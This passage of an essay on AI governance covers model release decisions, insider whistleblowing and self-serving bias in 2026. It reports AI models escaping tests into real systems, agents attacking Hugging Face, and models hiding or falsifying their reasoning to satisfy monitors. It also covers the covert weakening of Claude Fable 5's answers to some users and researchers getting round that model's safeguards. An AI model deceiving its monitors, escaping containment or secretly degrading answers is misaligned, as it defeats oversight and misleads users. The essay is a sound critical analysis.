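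Anthropic's judgment was therefore reasonable, though it had better evidence for one half of its claim than for the other. The decision was also easy to correct, because Anthropic had announced it and given its reasons, outsiders could test the model, and the company could release it later if the fears proved exaggerated.

The restriction could only delay the spread of such abilities, for the same reason that physicists could not keep fission secret. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer believed that anyone could keep these abilities from people who would misuse them. Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. It relied on separate AI systems to detect dangerous requests, rather than on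 a list of trusted users. When these systems detect a dangerous request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said that people hired to defeat these safeguards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round them, though the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one.

### The limits that users could not see

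Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to users who asked for help building the most advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers found the paragraph within hours and were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

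Secretly weakening a model's answers can mislead honest users, who may conclude that a method has failed when the answer was deliberately weakened. Some of the people most likely to be misled were researchers trying to make AI safer. The company could have replied that it had published the rule and kept only its use secret, as a health inspector does with the time of a visit, but an inspection doesn't change the food that customers get. An open refusal would have denied rivals the same help without deceiving anyone.

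Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging other people's attempts to do the same. Anthropic may sincerely have believed its own research was safer, but its rivals presumably believe that about their own research too.

### If companies have no mandate, may researchers resist them?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) argues that AI companies are putting everyone at risk without permission. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the taxi whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them. Any sane family would refuse, he argues, but the driver at least asked. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing, had asked almost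 none of the eight billion people who might be affected.

Häggström puts the risk of catastrophe from current AI development above 10%. Many experts would dispute that figure, but his argument does not depend on it. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. If every new model carried that much risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

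The medical model of consent is hard to apply to AI. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could refuse a new technology, nobody could introduce one, and people who cannot refuse have not consented. Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and that they do not have it.

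Some people go further and argue that if a company may endanger the public without asking, a researcher should not need permission to remove the danger. If the taxi driver accelerates towards the bridge without asking, a passenger needs no mandate to pull the handbrake, because the driver had no right to take the risk.

The usual reply is that one party's lack of authority doesn't give authority to another. If a man builds a shed on land he doesn't own, his neighbour doesn't become the owner. This is correct, and Estlund's argument implies that researchers can't claim a right to decide AI policy just because the companies have no such right. But the passenger who pulls the handbrake is defending people from a threat, not claiming to be in charge, and people can often defend others without any authority.

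But defending others is justified only under certain conditions, and secretly sabotaging a training run meets few of them. The researcher, like the bus passenger who distrusted a bridge, usually faces a disputed danger and has time to try something milder. Ruining one company's model may also give the lead to a less careful rival, whereas pulling the handbrake stops the only car heading for the gap. Sabotage can itself be dangerous. If an engineer corrupts the training data and the company doesn't notice, it may release a model with hidden faults to millions of people, who did not consent to that risk either.

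The same argument also works for people with the opposite fears. In April an Anthropic engineer might have believed that the restriction on Mythos Preview left thousands of hospitals and water companies open to attack. By this reasoning, the engineer could have leaked the model because the company had no mandate to choose who got protection. An engineer at another company who believed that AI would soon cure cancer could disable its safety tests because managers had no mandate to delay a cure. Since the argument permits the sabotage, the leak and the disabled tests, no one can use it to choose among them.

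Companies have one advantage over a saboteur, because others can hold them to account. Legislators can regulate a company, customers can leave it, and people it harms can sue it, but nobody can do these things to a saboteur they don't know about. This accountability falls well short of a public mandate, because a legislature that has never voted on a danger has not approved it.

The companies' lack of a public mandate still weakens their case for keeping evidence of danger confidential, since the people at risk have a strong claim to know about it. A company that never asked the public has little basis for objecting that an employee who resigns and warns people was not elected to do so. The lack of a mandate also strengthens the case for laws that would give somebody accountable the power to decide.

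### What the polls can and cannot authorise

Häggström believes that a silent majority in the West would like to slow the race towards AI more capable than humans. Polls partly support him. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Gallup, 2025), Americans were asked to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while about one in ten wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

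In a British YouGov poll, 87% backed a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than human". ControlAI, a campaign group that wants such limits, commissioned the poll, which Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*.

Poll results depend on how the question is worded. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so somebody who mainly wanted to protect their bank details would have chosen the slower option too. A law requiring proof of safety sounds reasonable to almost anyone, but if no developer can supply the proof, it amounts to a ban, which fewer people support. Few respondents had heard serious arguments on both sides before they answered, and they had nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

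Even a well-worded poll is not a mandate, because it appoints nobody, sets no limits on what anyone may do, and gives the public no way to withdraw its permission. The slim majority of New Zealanders who supported the rabbit virus in 1994 did not authorise any farmer to smuggle it in. The people in these polls were asked about laws and government rules, so their answers are not evidence that they would support sabotage by a researcher.

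### Laws, auditors and outside evaluators

American states have begun to regulate how companies make these decisions. California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for danger and respond to it, and to report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). It also protects whistleblowers. New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

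The companies write the frameworks themselves, so a weak framework could satisfy much of the law. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Breaking a voluntary commitment may embarrass a company but is not in itself illegal.

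Outside evaluators have also started to work inside the companies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could ask for narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. A month later *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar arrangements between OpenAI and four organisations, including METR, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

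An outside evaluator with access to the safety review records could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. Sutskever accused Altman of dishonesty about a safety review without knowing whether the model had been through it, and an evaluator could have told the board. But the company decides which evaluators to admit and what they may see, and an evaluator who finds something alarming has no power to stop a release.

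In June, the US government showed that it could stop an AI company. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the model or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, but their letter to the company gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a clear and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

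Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company announced a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Officials lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

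Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the order a mistake, but its complaint about the process was fair. The officials had legal authority that no researcher or company director has. Hundreds of millions of users lost a product for more than two weeks without an official explanation that outsiders could test. Congress could require such an explanation, a deadline for review and a right of appeal.

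## AI company employees who resign, warn or disclose

Outsiders know about many of the dangers inside AI companies only because employees told them. Some employees resigned and explained why, some criticised the company while still working for it, and some talked to reporters anonymously. These acts are easier to justify than sabotage. But employees usually have obligations under their contracts and to their colleagues, and an insider's false alarm can mislead people who can't check it.

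### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable rather than safer. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

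His claims were narrower than many retellings of them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) thinks people who repeat the warning should keep its "could". Anyone forecasting extinction by 2030 would have to explain how dangerous abilities would appear, why companies would deploy them, and how the models would defeat every safeguard.

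Some critics attacked Coxon himself. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy. But he defends Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but no evidence that he was right. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

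Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

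These replies were more informative than Coxon's posts because colleagues who could easily have kept quiet confirmed his claim about what they believed. Their confirmation did not show that the belief was true or that insiders' probability estimates are reliable.

### What followed the resignation and what it caused

Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Leike and Sharma had given similar warnings. Part of the difference may be that Coxon's colleagues backed him, whereas those of earlier leavers had mostly stayed silent, according to the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. The timing also helped, because models at OpenAI and Anthropic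 had broken out of tests and into real computer systems over the summer.

It is harder to show that Coxon's resignation changed anyone's decisions. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026), but he had already been working on one. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had championed light regulation of AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon may well have prompted that remark, but it doesn't show how Cruz would vote.

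On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Planning for this probably began before Coxon resigned on 8 September, though the resignation may have affected when the essay came out. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN the day after the essay was published, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

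Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. Coxon was at Stanford that month, still arguing for a slowdown, Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

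Coxon's clearest effect, apart from the attention he drew, was to get other insiders to say in public what they already believed. Hubinger and Marks were answering him, and would probably not have written what they did that week if he had left quietly. The employees who signed July's statement on pacing AI development would have signed it anyway, and Sanders would probably still have had a bill and Amodei a plan.

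### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Speaking out was much harder for departing employees in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the agreement also forbade signatories to mention its existence. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and told the New York Times that his shares had been worth about $1.7 million.

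Because the agreement not to criticize the company was itself secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. That silence was therefore weak evidence that all was well, as was the silence of the Chinese laboratories that had the coronavirus genome in January 2020.

Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. He also wrote that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or cancel their shares.

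In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had earned
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
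- to let staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. But a company hotline does not meet the request for a channel to outsiders, and the reply included no promise to tolerate the publication of confidential information.

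A company has reason to resist that last commitment, because under the letter's terms the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. Among several thousand employees, the least patient would tend to decide first, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The thirteen signatories partly met this objection by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. A company could therefore reduce leaks by building a process that employees trust.

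Kokotajlo also made a claim that others could check. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing an early form of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then investigated further and confirmed that it had run the test without the board's review. The incident shows that a safety procedure failed, but it is little evidence for Kokotajlo's view that AI will more likely than not cause a catastrophe. A manager can fix the procedure without accepting that forecast.

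### Two dozen anonymous sources

*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the newest internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

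Readers can check some of the background. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly shown that they have stronger models than they sell. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Independent investigators have written about the attack on Hugging Face, which also involved unreleased models. Both companies replied publicly, and neither denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

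Readers cannot check the tests or find out how many of the sources had seen one rather than heard about it. Someone "familiar with the internal debates" may not work at either company, and some sources were outsiders. Readers also cannot tell how common it is to think that the newest models could never be released safely. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them and only 1% thought so, that would be 80 people, more than enough to supply the sources for one article. Two dozen people who work in the same few teams may also have based their opinions on the same alarming result.

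The article is good evidence that a serious dispute exists inside both companies, but weaker evidence about which side is right, because its sources are anonymous. They had understandable reasons to stay anonymous, and a careful reporter can discard sources who seem confused or malicious. But a named critic can answer follow-up questions, and others can look at what he worked on and what he stands to gain, as they did with Coxon. Readers of anonymous claims have to trust that the reporter made those checks.

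### Two accounts of justified whistleblowing

In the 1980s the philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for whistleblowing that many textbooks still use. He was thinking mainly of engineers who discover that a product is dangerous. He argued that employees may go public if their company will do serious and considerable harm and they have told a superior and then tried the other internal channels, up to the board if necessary, without result.

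Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will bring about the necessary change. Requiring employees to report internally first protects a company from damage that a conversation could have prevented. The two further conditions protect employees, because few people think anyone must ruin a career for a warning that nobody will believe.

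Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), argued that this account fits real whistleblowers badly. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch in cold weather in January 1986, but his managers overruled him. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard, and he then testified to the commission that investigated. His testimony could not save the crew, so a theory based on preventing harm does not easily explain why he ought to have given it.

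Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. People ought to reveal what they know if they learned it through work for an organisation they joined voluntarily, the organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. They must have good grounds for believing this, and they must be right. They don't need to show that disclosure will succeed, because the point is to stop taking part in the wrong.

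### Applying them to a forecast of catastrophe

A forecast that AI may kill everyone easily satisfies De George's condition about harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as certainly killing 80 million. With stakes that large, almost any probability above zero seems serious enough, so the condition no longer separates well-founded warnings from poor ones. Warnings then have to be judged mainly on their evidence, which is where the forecaster is weakest, because no document can prove what a model that doesn't exist yet will do.

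But an employee can often document the facts behind a forecast, such as that a model escaped from a test, that a manager shortened a safety review, or that a company had no written plan for controlling its next model. Marcus makes a similar distinction. He thinks Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were outside his expertise.

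Requiring employees to report internally also makes less sense for a forecast than for a specific finding. The requirement is based on the assumption that managers either don't know about a danger or might act once told. At Anthropic, the chief executive was already writing essays about the danger, so a researcher who reported a general fear of extinction would have told him nothing new. But if a colleague has misreported a test result, a manager may not know and can correct it quickly.

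In early September, anyone who had looked at Leike's and Sharma's resignations would have expected Coxon's warning to get a week of attention and change little. On De George's account, then, Coxon probably had no duty to publish it, though he may well have been permitted to.

Davis's theory applies more easily when no law has been broken, since a company can do moral wrong legally. If, as Häggström argues, it is wrong to expose the whole world to a serious risk without its consent, then the wrong is happening now, whether or not a catastrophe follows. A researcher could be complicit in it even if their forecast for 2030 proved wrong. But Amodei thinks careful companies make the world safer than it would be without them, and if he is right, working for one may not be wrong. Insiders know more than outsiders about how models behave, but not about what the public would consent to.

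Complicity also depends on the researcher's job. Coxon's pretraining work directly made models more capable, while a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour contributes less obviously to the danger and may reduce it. Someone who only wants to stop contributing can leave silently, as Rotblat left Los Alamos. Davis's theory justifies speaking as well only if the researcher's earlier work is still in the models and silence helps the company keep using it in ways the public might reject.

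### Leaving, staying and speaking

Employees who agree about the danger can still disagree about how to respond. Their main options differ in who hears the concern and how each tends to fail.

| Choice | Who hears the concern | What the employee risks or gives up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning and explaining why | Anyone who is interested | Salary, often shares, and access to new evidence | The news passes, and someone less worried takes the job |
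| Staying to work on safety | Colleagues and managers | Some freedom to speak | The work makes the company look safer than it is |
| Speaking while employed | Anyone who is interested | Promotion, or permission to give interviews | Listeners cannot tell what the speaker has left out |
| Reporting to a regulator in confidence | A few officials | Little, if the law protects the report | Officials lack the power, skill or interest to act |

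Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed, and both may have had sound reasons. Coxon stopped contributing to AI capabilities that he thought were growing too fast. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone whose job is to reduce the danger, and might replace him with someone who worries less. Advising all worried employees to quit, or all of them to stay, would not account for this difference between jobs.

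The argument for staying can justify almost anything. An employee who reasons "if I leave, someone worse will take my place" is reasoning as the companies do when they refuse to stop because a rival would carry on. No single event is bad enough to defeat this argument, since the replacement could always be worse. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that failed a particular safety test, and giving the note to a friend outside the company.

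Speaking while employed combines the two, and Hubinger shows that it is possible. Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November, eleven weeks after Hubinger agreed with Coxon. But Anthropic advertises its concern about safety, so punishing him for sharing it would have looked foolish. An employee who attacked a particular product, or worked at a company with a different image, might fare worse. The audience also has to consider what an employee would find awkward to say. Hubinger added to his warning that Anthropic was trying its best, which he may believe but which is also the easiest thing for an employee to add.

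A confidential report to an official suits evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for bypassing a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons. Trained people can test the claim before it causes panic, but the public cannot see whether anyone has acted on it. Szilard's petition against bombing Japan went to the right government, but an assistant filed it away. An employee who reports this way should therefore ask for an acknowledgement, keep a lawful record of the report, and decide how long to wait before trying another official.

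### Should safety researchers take a public stance?

One argument for the public stance that Bagiński and Buteau recommend, which includes support for a ban, is that silence suggests there is little danger. Politicians who want to know whether the danger is real look at how the experts behave, and they see them going to work every day and giving cheerful interviews about technical progress. Companies also cite their safety research to justify being allowed to continue. A researcher who privately thinks that everyone should stop therefore helps reassure people about something he or she finds reckless.

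Employees also face a coordination problem, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled in 1978. Suppose five colleagues share a worry. One will speak whatever happens, another will speak if one person already has, and the rest are waiting for two, three and four others. All five end up speaking. But if the second colleague decides to wait for two others instead of one, the first speaks alone, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Outsiders would see a revolt in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second. This may partly explain why Leike's warning faded and Coxon's did not, and it means that one more person speaking can occasionally matter a great deal.

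Researchers reject the advice for several reasons, most simply because they disagree with it. Some take the risk seriously but oppose a ban because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, or because they think governments would never agree to one or would design it badly. Calling for a ban would be dishonest of them, and others would be wrong to treat their silence as a sign of corruption.

Others agree with much of the warning but expect to achieve more by raising concerns inside the company. A researcher who embarrasses the company on a podcast may lose permission to give interviews, and perhaps the trust of the managers who decide whether to fix a dangerous model. An internal memo could change more minds at the company. These employees also think a few more researchers would add little by speaking publicly, because famous scientists have already warned the public.

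Later events have weakened that last objection. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, but Lichtenberg judges that neither his departure nor those that followed had the effect of Coxon's. Politicians apparently learned something from serving employees that they had not learned from retired ones. The objection about influence is harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot see when a trusted researcher has quietly prevented a dangerous release. But it also suits people who would rather not speak, so those who rely on it should be able to name something their influence has changed.

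A reasonable compromise is to ask researchers to be honest about risk instead of asking them to support a particular policy. Those who believe their industry is taking an unacceptable risk can say so when they discuss their work in public, even if they have no idea what Congress should do. Those who think the risk is small can say so too. The public would then learn how researchers' opinions are divided, which a petition with a single demand tends to hide. It would help if companies let staff do this without asking permission each time, since the public learns less from views that the press office must approve.

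### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees a legal channel that Kokotajlo did not have. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced models. They may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

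Such an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, and does not have to prove that the company has broken a law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The causes it covers include models that escape their developer's control. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay their lawyers' fees.

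SB 53's protection is narrow. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have counted as a covered employee. The law does not protect posts on X or conversations with journalists, so Axios' sources could not have relied on it for what they told Mills. A general belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may not count as a *specific* danger, but a report that a particular model had defeated its monitoring during a test probably would.

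These limits are partly defensible because they steer people towards recipients who can check a claim and keep dangerous details private. But an attorney general's office has few people who can judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning, and an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide, and protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. It would also protect reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and no employment contract could take that right away.

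Congress had not passed such a law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argued for one in 2026. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

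## How far insiders can trust their own judgment

A court can decide afterwards whether a whistleblower had reasonable cause to believe in a danger, but employees have to assess their own belief before they act. Psychologists have studied for decades how this kind of self-assessment can go wrong. Their results apply equally to an executive who is sure that a model is safe and an engineer who is sure that it isn't.

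### How wishes affect reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people believe what they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and do not notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason about risk, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists sometimes reason this way too.

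In one of Kunda's own experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risks as mild. The comparison with men helps to answer an old objection to such studies, that coffee drinkers may doubt bad news about coffee because they already thought it harmless. Men who drank a lot of coffee presumably thought so too, but the danger described in the article did not apply to them.

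In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment. Everyone read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. Each side found faults in the study it disliked, such as a small sample or a missing control, and the two sides ended up further apart. But Kunda points out that after reading just one study, and before seeing any criticism of it, both sides had moved towards its conclusion. More recent work suggests this is the usual response. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found no general tendency for people to move away from evidence they disliked. People's wishes seem to slow their response to unwelcome evidence more often than they reverse it.

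Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied people who had money at stake, using a design described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006). Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Each guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a bonus for coming close. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees mounting every five minutes. In an experiment published in 1995, half the pairs learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and the other half learned it afterwards. Among those who knew beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. People apparently find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to bias a fair estimate they have already made.

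Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs who knew their roles beforehand again settled less often, because they gave more weight to the arguments on their own side. But the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a statistical comparison of the two results favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. A fairer reading is that the bias probably exists but is smaller than the original figures suggest.

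In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate in a simulated labour dispute and found that giving them more background information made their ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving. This should worry anyone who works on AI risk, because a complicated dispute gives people more facts to choose from, and the dispute about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is unusually complicated.

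### Seeing bias in other people

People who know about these biases readily notice them in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how prone they and the average American were to eight biases. The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. In a second survey, students also thought they were less biased than their classmates, although the gap was smaller.

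In another of their studies, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against their fellow students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and were asked how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them lower. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and a few said they had been too modest. Some of them were surely right, since about half of any group is better than its typical member. But if that was true of about 45 of the 91, at least 34 had overrated themselves, and many of these did not admit it.

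In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. These students were more likely to think that the score had influenced their partner's opinion than that it had influenced their own.

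FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, with mixed results. The main finding held up well, with people rating themselves as much less biased than others. Of 621 Americans in the biggest sample, only 18% said they had overrated themselves. But the original researchers had thought that people were realistic about faults they could see, such as procrastination, and in the larger samples people flattered themselves about those too.

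Knowing about a bias does little to remove it, though a researcher who has read all this may feel better protected. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier experiment in which telling negotiators about self-serving bias changed neither their estimates nor how often they settled. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

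### Pressures in both directions

AI researchers have a financial reason to think the danger is small, because their salaries are high and many hold shares whose value depends on their company's growth. They also don't want to believe that colleagues they like are doing something terrible. Jason Dana and George Loewenstein reported in 2003 that doctors thought gifts from drug companies influenced other doctors but not themselves, and AI researchers may think the same about their shares.

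Other pressures encourage insiders to think the danger is large. A safety researcher who believes that AI could end the world within a few years can see their job as one of the most important in history. Their friends may share the belief and think less of people who doubt it. People also like the idea of being the one who saw the danger and stopped it, particularly if they grew up on stories in which this happens. An employee who has given up a fortune to warn the public has a strong motive to keep believing the warning.

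The two kinds of pressure can also combine. An employee of a careful company who believes that AI is extremely dangerous, and that careful people must therefore build it first, can keep both their salary and their sense of importance. The belief may still be true, but anyone who holds it should be suspicious of how convenient it is for them.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly these pressures affect AI researchers, and pointing to a motive does not refute a belief. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he estimated the risk, and could have had financial reasons to lower his estimate and social reasons to raise it. A critic who dismisses the estimate because of his motives has to let him dismiss the critic's view on the same grounds. Given these pressures, neither side can treat its own sincerity as evidence that it is right.

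### When sound reasoning should still lose confidence

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable a person's own judgment is, rather than about the question she is judging. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient and chooses a treatment. A nurse then reminds the doctor that she has been on duty for 36 hours. The doctor knows that tired doctors often make mistakes they cannot detect, so she becomes less confident and rechecks her work.

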